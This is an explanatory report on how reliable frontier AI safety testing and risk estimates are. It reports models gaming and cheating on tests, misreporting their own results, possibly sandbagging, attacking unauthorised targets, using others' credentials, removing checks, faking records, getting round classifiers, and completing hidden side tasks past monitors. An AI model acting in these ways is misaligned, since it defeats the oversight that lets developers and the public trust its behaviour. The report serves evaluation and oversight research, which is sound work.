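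The decision on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed this pattern. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. After deciding that Astra had reached this level, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it and monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

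Alignment tests and capability tests go wrong in different ways. A capability test underestimates what a model can do if the model performs below its best. An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by respecting a warning, but the result is misleading if the model behaves differently in real use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before release. Both reviews draw on these tests, so the same error could lead both to approve an unsafe model.

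### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers can fail at it by writing poor instructions, leaving out useful tools or stopping too early. So although a high score proves that a model has an ability, a low score may only mean that the testers failed to elicit it.

If a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, a tester who tries once will most likely record a failure. But an attacker who can try ten times and recognise a success has a 65% chance of getting at least one.

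Test results also depend on computing power, because models can do better when they work on a problem for longer. Testers usually cap how much an agent may use. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the cap changed how capable agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast the frontier seemed to move. A cap set for last year's models can therefore distort both a decision based on one test and the trend people use to judge whether safeguards are keeping pace.

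Refusals cause a different problem, since a model that declines to answer a biology question may still know the answer. OpenAI counts refusals as successes on some of its tests to get an upper bound on ability. This is suitably cautious for deciding on safeguards, but it makes models harder to compare, because one that refuses more often will appear more capable.

### METR's ruler is too short

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The length of a task is the time skilled people need for it, whatever time the model takes. METR assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, along a curve that can be written as

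$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *P*(*t*) is the chance that the model completes a task of length *t*, *h* is the time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Estimating a model's time horizon this way works well if there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. But only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. If a model can do most of the long tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the assumed curve.

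A simplified example with five 16-hour tasks and *β* set to 1 shows how unstable the estimate becomes. If a model solves three of the tasks, its estimated horizon is 24 hours. If it solves four, the estimate jumps to 64 hours, and if it solves all five, the estimate has no upper limit. Lowering *β* to 0.6 would raise the 64-hour estimate to about 160 hours. METR fits its curve to all its tasks, which steadies the estimate somewhat, but the short tasks provide little evidence about how a strong model handles very long ones.

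In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. It counted those runs as failures for the lowest estimate and as successes for the highest. The gap between the two is a factor of 24, or about a year and a half to two years of progress if horizons double every four or five months. People comparing the speed of capabilities with the speed of safeguards could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on which estimate they used.

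A test at its ceiling can still be useful. If a framework called for stronger safeguards at an eight-hour horizon, all three figures would lead to the same decision. The ceiling matters when the threshold lies above it, or when people want to know how much more dangerous one model is than the last. ExploitBench, a test of cyber ability, has also reached its ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100%, so the test can't show whether the next model is better.

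The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but that takes a lot of skilled work. If testers wanted 50 tasks of 80 hours each and had three people attempt each one to establish its length, the attempts would take 12,000 hours, or six to seven years of full-time work for one person. By the time testers finished, those tasks might also be too easy for the strongest models.

### Cheating

Cheating in a test means getting the score without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding the answer key or exploiting a weakness in the grading program. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

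A model that cheats without being detected looks more capable than it is. But marking every cheat as a failure can make a model look less capable than it is, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. In a cyber test, breaking into the grading system may itself demonstrate the ability being tested. METR's choice between the three figures is therefore hard, and a careful tester would publish all of them.

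Detecting cheating also takes careful reading. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered a tempting shortcut. An automated grader flagged some solutions as cheating. Peralice at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's explanations looked honest, but the model had misreported numbers in its own code. A tester who trusted the explanations would have recorded less cheating than there was.

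### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is difficult to measure because researchers can't observe it directly. In 2025, researchers from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried to measure it by showing nine models 1,000 transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The models also guessed "test" too often.

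A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested without that prompt, so newer studies search models' written reasoning for comments about being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI with six models, comparing a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), such comments appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, depending on the model.

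The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. This doesn't show that Astra is less aware than the six models in the other study, because the tests and definitions differed. Comparing models within one developer's own tests is more useful. In a November 2026 system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

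OpenAI expects the problem to grow. In December, its *How we measure alignment* explained that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, made-up data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. An environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Even when OpenAI replays real conversations, a model can notice flaws in the simulated tool responses.

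Some clues come from the testing system rather than the task. The UK AI Security Institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

All the percentages based on written reasoning could be too low, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

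### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model could notice that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. In that case, the results would be valid even if the model noticed every test. Hsu and Arnesen's study offers some support for this possibility, since telling agents that they were being evaluated did not significantly change their performance.

The agents' beliefs about the test's purpose did affect their success rates, which rose substantially when Hsu and Arnesen told them the correct objective and fell substantially when they told them a wrong one. The pattern was similar when agents weren't told an objective. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, Infobae reports. A plausible explanation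 is that an agent on guard against malicious instructions might mistake a genuine warning for one.

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test therefore made the models look worse than they were in practice, whereas people usually worry that models will behave better under test. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample, so other tests could well make models look better than they are.

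An August 2026 experiment at Anthropic also found worse behaviour under test conditions. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help with terrorism or to escape onto the internet when an ordinary prompt asked it to, but it did such things when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. This bad behaviour might not stay confined to tests. Most users don't grade a chatbot, but coding agents routinely work with automated checks that look a lot like graders.

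Results for Claude Fable 5.2 point the other way. When peralice added a sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the share of runs in which it cheated on one task with a tempting shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the research very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison uses a single task. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added sentence hints at what the test measures as well as announcing a test.

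Together, these experiments suggest that recognising a test may improve a model's behaviour, worsen it or leave it unchanged. A developer therefore can't correct a model's score simply by measuring how often the model recognises tests and adjusting the score downwards.

The main worry with capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Kumari writes that Anthropic, in its risk report, considers that a human could instruct a model to do this, or that a model could do it by itself to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring.

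GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example, though the evidence is thin. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests. One outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model recognized it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. Differences in elicitation or in the choice of tasks could also explain the disagreement. OpenAI had already applied its safeguards for the "High" level in biology, so the remaining question was whether the model had reached "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the outside groups' biology results under "additional informational assessments", separate from the evaluations the company used to assess the thresholds. If in-house tests are more likely than outside tests to miss an ability, OpenAI is giving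 the most weight to the weaker evidence.

### Too little time, and too far from real use

Outside testers usually get only a short time with a model, which limits what they can find. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a tester who has time for 300 runs has only a 26% chance of seeing it, compared with 95% for a tester who has time for 3,000.

Longer visits by outside assessors should make safety tests more trustworthy. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months. The team can examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It can also test whether training gave models a reason to subvert their safeguards, which nobody could establish from a finished model's answers alone. OpenAI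 can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

Safety testers can also lose access to models. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

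Even thorough testing may not predict behaviour in a different setting. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But the UK AI Security Institute found that in its own simulations, Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

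Both results can be correct. Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of overreach without learning the general rule, or it may have recognised OpenAI's test more easily. A developer with only the 0% figure would have thought the problem was solved. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of these tests. The card now includes the warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

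OpenAI tries to offset these limits by combining fixed tests with two other sources of evidence. It monitors models during training and in real work, which avoids artificial test settings but can miss rare failures and anything its monitors don't recognise. It also uses AI agents as auditors, which repeatedly change the task and environment until a model misbehaves. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and making up replacement records without telling the user. The findings show that a model can misbehave in these ways, but not how often it would in ordinary use, because the auditors search for the conditions that cause failure.

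### What a clean result is worth

The value of a pass depends on what share of dangerous models the test catches and how common dangerous models are. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous, and assume that safe models always pass. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models will miss 20 of them. Those 20 pass along with the 800 safe ones, so a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If the test catches only 50%, then 100 dangerous models pass and the chance is 11%.

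The general formula is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{d(1-c)}{d(1-c) + (1-d)}$$

where *d* is the share of models that are dangerous and *c* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches.

| Dangerous models before testing (*d*) | Caught by the test (*c*) | Still dangerous after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 50% | 11% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% |

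The lower half of the table shows what happens as models become more capable. If half of all new models are dangerous instead of a fifth, a model that passes the same 90% test is almost four times as likely to be dangerous. A developer can therefore become less justified in relying on a good test, even if the test is as accurate as before.

Evaluation awareness would make a pass weaker evidence of safety by lowering *c*, the share of dangerous models that the test catches. Suppose a test catches 90% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it and none of the ones that recognise it. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test, *c* falls to 45%. If 20% of all models are dangerous, a model that passes then has a 12% chance of being dangerous.

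A second test, like a second layer of safeguards, helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If two independent tests each catch 50% of dangerous models, a model that passes both has a 5.9% chance of being dangerous. If every dangerous model that passes the first test also passes the second, the chance stays at 11%, the same as after one test. An outside tester who only repeats the developer's tests therefore adds less assurance than one who designs different tests.

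How low these chances need to be depends on how much harm a dangerous model would cause. If a dangerous model passed the test and caused 0.5 catastrophic events a year, a 2.4% chance of having released one would mean 0.012 expected events a year, slightly above the earlier limit of 0.01. To meet that limit, the test would have to catch about 92% of dangerous models if a fifth of models were dangerous, and 98% if half were.

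### Closing the gaps in testing

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of the problems frontier developers face and the technical practices they most urgently need. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes it as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. The institute plans to develop the practices with industry, so they are not yet a standard that a developer can pass or fail.

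The institute's other recent work aims to close gaps in safety testing. It has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the full record, which should make cheating easier to spot. Another tool, optstop, uses more computing power on results that are still uncertain and stops once an estimate is stable. The institute has also been attacking developers' internal monitors to find their weaknesses. On 1 October it described security changes to its own testing systems, after agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

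OpenAI recommended in September that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits that block further progress if models exceed them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such a limit is sensible, but it would have to cover cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. Otherwise a model could meet the limit by leaving that recognition out of its written reasoning.

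Testing is improving if the known sources of error shrink. In that case, scores would level off as testers allow more computing power, suggesting that the scores are close to a model's best performance. The strongest models would still fail a fair share of the hardest tasks. METR's three ways of counting cheating would give similar time horizons, and in-house and outside testers would agree more often or could explain why they didn't. The gap between behaviour in tests and in real use, which Hsu and Arnesen's team has started to track, would narrow.

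Some tests are already good enough to support a claim that one model is safer than another. OpenAI found that models with better scores on its warnings test also tended to do better in real use, even though the test got the actual rates wrong. Such a test can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because that requires accurate rates.

To rely on a pass, a developer would need to know what share of dangerous models its test catches. One way to find out is to create models with a known dangerous ability or habit, train some of them to hide it, and give them to testers who don't know which ones they are. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) in an exercise of this type. Such exercises need many models, because testers would have to catch all of 29 to be 95% confident that their test catches at least 90%,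 and all of 149 to be equally confident that it catches at least 98%. They would also need reason to believe that models with planted flaws resemble ones that became dangerous on their own, and would have to repeat much of the exercise for each more capable generation.

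## Estimating the risk that remains

Tests of models and safeguards produce separate findings, such as capability scores, hours of red-teaming and rates of misbehaviour, which a developer then has to combine into a judgement about residual risk. Developers usually state that judgement as a word, such as "low". They can also set out the argument for it in a safety case, or calculate a numerical estimate.

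### How "very low" became "low"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it rated the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "very low". In August it raised the rating for its models to "low". It gave the same rating to Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and to Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic based its case that the model was low risk mostly on a comparison with Fable 5, which was at least as capable and which it had already rated as very low risk. It reported that Opus 5 showed no new worrying behaviour. Monitoring of internal use caught Opus 5 trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and occasionally trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. The model appeared to be trying to finish its user's task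 rather than pursuing a goal of its own. This is decent evidence about everyday misbehaviour, but even a rate this low could mean many cases. If Anthropic checked 100 million outputs, 0.01% would be 10,000 cases.

Rating each model against the last one can also hide a gradual rise in risk. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, so in the company's view the risk had already risen while the label stayed the same.

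The label did change in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to incidents during cybersecurity tests, which had made the company less certain, although it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". Anthropic deserves credit for letting bad news override its own reasoning. But readers now can't work out the rating from the published argument, because the rating partly reflects the company's doubts about that argument, and nobody outside the company knows how large those doubts are.

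A second Anthropic rating turned out to have been too favourable. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company retroactively worsened its assessment for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. An outsider relying on the earlier rating could not have known it was too favourable.

The system cards give no probabilities for these ratings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change ties its verbal ratings to numbers, so "very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. A scale like that would let readers tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" was a tenfold increase or a small adjustment near a boundary.

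### The argument behind the rating

In its 186-page August risk report, Anthropic structures its argument about misalignment like a calculation. It lists eight routes by which a misaligned model could help cause a catastrophe. For example, the model could quietly do poor work on safety research, plant flaws in code for a later model to exploit, corrupt the training data of its successors, or copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic then separately considers misalignment it has already seen, misalignment it might have missed that affects most of what a model does, and misalignment it might have missed that appears only in certain situations.

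| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Chance that nobody stops the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and limited to some situations | Rated together with harm | Low | Low |

The risk in each row is the product of its entries, so calculating it requires numbers for words like "high" and "low." If "high" means nearly certain and "low" means 10%, the risk in the first row is about 1%. If "low" means 1%, the risk is about 0.01%. Two readers could accept every entry in the row and still reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

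Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic has not observed severe misalignment and treats this as evidence that there is little of it, which is sound only if a misaligned model would probably get caught. The emphasis had been different in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, which began its case on sabotage with prior expectations based on experience with earlier models and the incentives in training.

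Test results for Mythos 5.1 give some reason to doubt the claim about covert ability. Anthropic tested it on LinuxArena, where a model tries to complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. Against a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had succeeded in 15% against a monitor built on the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at its release. That is a defensible reading of mixed results, but with reasoning off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded more often than its predecessor had, even though it faced a stronger monitor.

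### What outside reviewers found

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and has seen material the public has not. The first was a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the company planned to leave out.

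METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though the reviewers wanted more analysis in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is much more critical. It concludes that the section does not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the same model automating research.

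METR was judging Anthropic's argument here, and a badly supported conclusion can still be true. The finding is useful because Anthropic's rating was "very low" both for a case that METR found clearly presented and for one it found inadequate, so the ratings alone would not have shown the difference.

Anthropic revised both reports while METR was reviewing them. METR therefore published two versions of each review and promised to write another if the public text changed in a way that affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a company could get a good review of a careful draft and then publish a different report.

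The depth of outside work varies a lot. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member and ten working days of access to the model. METR ran three tests of its own and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic accurately describes this as consistent with its own assessment. But METR stated that it had not set out to verify whether the model stayed below any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its work was not an audit of the company's decision.

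The August report, in which the ratings got worse, seems to have had less outside scrutiny than the earlier ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review but had not. A review would have been particularly valuable this time because the report covers "Model 2", an internal system that Axios describes as apparently more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, so outsiders can't test it unless the company invites them.

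METR has also written its own assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its authorisation. An assessor who writes the report can choose the question and apply it to several companies at once, whereas a reviewer of a company's report mostly has to follow the company's framing.

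### What goes into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as covering a system's deployment in a given context. The case starts with a specific top-level claim, for example that a coding agent used inside a company will not copy its own parameters to an outside server. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, perhaps that the agent can't reach the stored parameters, that network limits would stop such a large transfer, and that monitors would detect an attempt. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a penetration test or a measured detection rate, and an explanation of why that evidence supports it.

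A good case also lists its assumptions and the ways it could fail, called defeaters. If the monitoring claim assumes that the agent works on company servers, giving the agent access to an employee's laptop would undermine the claim, and the developer should redo that part of the case before granting that access. A reviewer of a safety case can point to the claim that lacks support, whereas the *International AI Safety Report*'s phrase "improving but insufficient" doesn't identify what to repair.

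The strength of a safety argument depends on how its claims fit together as well as on how strong each one is. Anthropic argues in four steps that it would stop most misaligned behaviour in internal use. A model would have to make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic is watching, its monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then prevent the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only about 66%. To be 99% confident in all four, Anthropic would need to be about 99.75% confident in each.

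Other parts of the argument instead use several reasons to support the same conclusion. Anthropic gives four separate reasons to think that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely, and if one fails the others may still be enough. This structure is stronger, provided the reasons don't share a weakness. But a model with strong covert abilities could undermine several of them at once, since it might have fooled both the people who observed earlier models and those who assessed the current one.

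*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes arguments that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe from arguments that controls would stop it or that it can be trusted not to try. Inability is the easiest to show for a weak model, but that argument stops holding as capabilities grow. Before it fails, a developer that has relied on it must build a case based on controls or trustworthiness, for which evidence is harder to get.

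Other industries have long used safety cases, sometimes badly. Britain required them for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. Operators had to show how they would control major hazards on their own installation, rather than only comply with general rules. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared and checked the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.

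AI developers could easily repeat that mistake, since a company that writes a safety case usually wants to go ahead. One remedy is to pay a separate team to attack the case. Another is to set the standard of evidence before anyone sees the results.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run continues. This would be a considerable change, because developers have mostly tied their strictest checks to release. The requirement makes sense for models that can act on the outside world during training. That August, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal cyber test.

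A case for continuing a training run is harder to write than one for release, because the model will have changed by the time the next stage ends. Evidence from a saved copy of the model may support training for another week but not for another three months. The developer would have to state how much further training the case covers and what results would stop the run early. The proposal's value also depends on who can reject a case. If only the company's executives can, the proposal makes their decision more disciplined but provides no outside check.

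### Turning an attack scenario into a number

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much AI adds to cyber risk. The work came from SaferAI, the organisation that scored the safety frameworks. It covers nine scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and harm. The researchers divided every attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods that runs from scouting a target to stealing or destroying its data.

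The researchers then estimated the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage a successful attack does. Experts made estimates in a Delphi study, in which participants answer separately, see the group's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. Because nine scenarios require many estimates, the researchers also used language models to simulate experts.

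The human and simulated experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, or on BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. When a stronger model appears, an assessor can enter its score and recalculate the risk.

The following example uses the same structure with invented numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
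|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times |
| Attacks per group each year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of completing every step | 10% | 18% | 1.8 times |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 times |
| Damage per year | $20 million | $101 million | 5.1 times |

No single factor even doubles, yet the damage grows fivefold. People who look at each factor separately could easily miss this.

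Because every estimate is uncertain, Barrett and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each factor from its plausible range and multiplies the values to show how the results spread. Suppose each of the four factors in the invented example is 90% likely to lie between a third of its estimate and three times its estimate, with errors that are independent and symmetrical in proportion. The yearly damage with AI would then be 90% likely to fall between about $11 million and $910 million. Its average would be about $250 million, well above the central estimate, because a few very bad outcomes raise it.

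Even that range holds only if the experts' errors partly cancel out. If the experts are too optimistic about everything, perhaps because they all underestimate how quickly criminals adopt new tools, the range widens to between about $1.3 million and $8 billion. A published range can therefore be far too narrow even when every expert is honest about their uncertainty.

Barrett and colleagues found that AI helped attackers across their scenarios by making attacks faster and more effective and widening the range of targets, but the factors responsible differed between scenarios. Defenders can use that finding even if they doubt the totals, because a scenario in which AI mainly increases the number of attackers calls for different defences from one in which it mainly raises their success rate. However, the model can't account for further progress once AI systems solve every problem in the benchmarks.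 The simulated experts also need checking against real ones, since a language model may reproduce gaps in the literature it was trained on.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters for direct estimates of biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if closed models were also protected and screening of DNA orders was mandatory. In the terms used here, AI adds 1.2 percentage points of inherent risk, and safeguards reduce that increase to 0.1 points.

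One checkable input to this forecast was badly wrong. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that test result after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model appeared to have reached it by April 2025. Mythos 5.1 has since scored 0.58 on Anthropic's updated version of the test, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. This is a reason to treat the 1.5% as a rough guide, though it doesn't prove the figure wrong, since judging when AI will pass a test is a different skill from judging what happens afterwards.

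### Layers that fail together

Suppose a developer has three safeguards and tests each one separately. Each stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. Now suppose that for 2% of attacks, something defeats all three layers at once. It might be a trick that fools every classifier because they learned from the same data, or a software fault that sends traffic past all of them. The other 98% of attacks face independent layers as before, so the total becomes

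$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 21 get through instead of one.

The developer would learn nothing about this from better tests of the separate layers. It might also waste money on a fourth layer with the same weakness, which would lower the total only from 2.1% to 2.0%, while halving the shared weakness would lower it to 1.1%. To find shared weaknesses, testers have to attack the whole system. If they sampled attacks at random, they would need about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing a 2% shared failure at least once.

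Unnoticed gaps have a similar effect. Anthropic's classifier gap suggests that a layer can be missing for eleven months. If one of the three layers were missing for that much of a year, about 0.9% of that year's attacks would get through rather than 0.1%, even if the other two failed completely independently of each other. An estimate of residual risk should include the chance that a safeguard is not running.

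Arguments about repeated attempts by a misaligned model also assume that the attempts are independent. If a catastrophe required four covert successes and the model had a 22% chance of each, it would then have about a 0.2% chance of managing all four. But if the first attempt succeeded because the model had found a blind spot in the monitor, the later ones would probably succeed too, and the chance of all four could be close to 22%.

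### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Suppose testers make 3,000 attacks on a system and none succeeds. The true failure rate need not be zero. If it is *f*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

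For 3,000 trials this is 0.1%. In the worked example that began with 1,000 attempts a year, the developer needed a failure rate of 0.1% to get under the limit in year 3, so 3,000 trials without a failure would be just enough. If the danger grew tenfold, the developer would need 30,000 such trials. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to show a 0.1% rate from 3,000 to about 4,700.

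These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real attacks, and red-team trials often fall short on both counts. If the 3,000 attacks were really 30 ideas with 100 small variations of each, the developer might learn little more from them than from 30 trials, and the failure rate could still be nearly 10%. And if one real attacker in ten uses a method that the testers never thought of, the true rate could be as high as 10%, however many trials ended without a failure. More trials reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but only a wider variety of attackers and methods reduces the uncertainty that comes from untested methods.

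### A laboratory trial with novices

Any error in the estimate of inherent risk also carries over into the estimate of residual risk, and the inherent risk is disputed. For biological weapons, much of the dispute is about whether AI models' high test scores mean that they can help a beginner do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material.

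Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into competent virologists.

The trial is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. With only nine successes in total, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about four-fifths to AI nearly tripling it. Even if AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have detected a significant difference less than a third of the time. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest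 benefit seems most likely, but it is still possible that AI gave no benefit.

The trial isn't conclusive for later models, because models have improved a lot since and people have had more practice using them. It also provides little evidence about someone with a biology degree, or about a novice who keeps trying for a year. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with a 2026 model.

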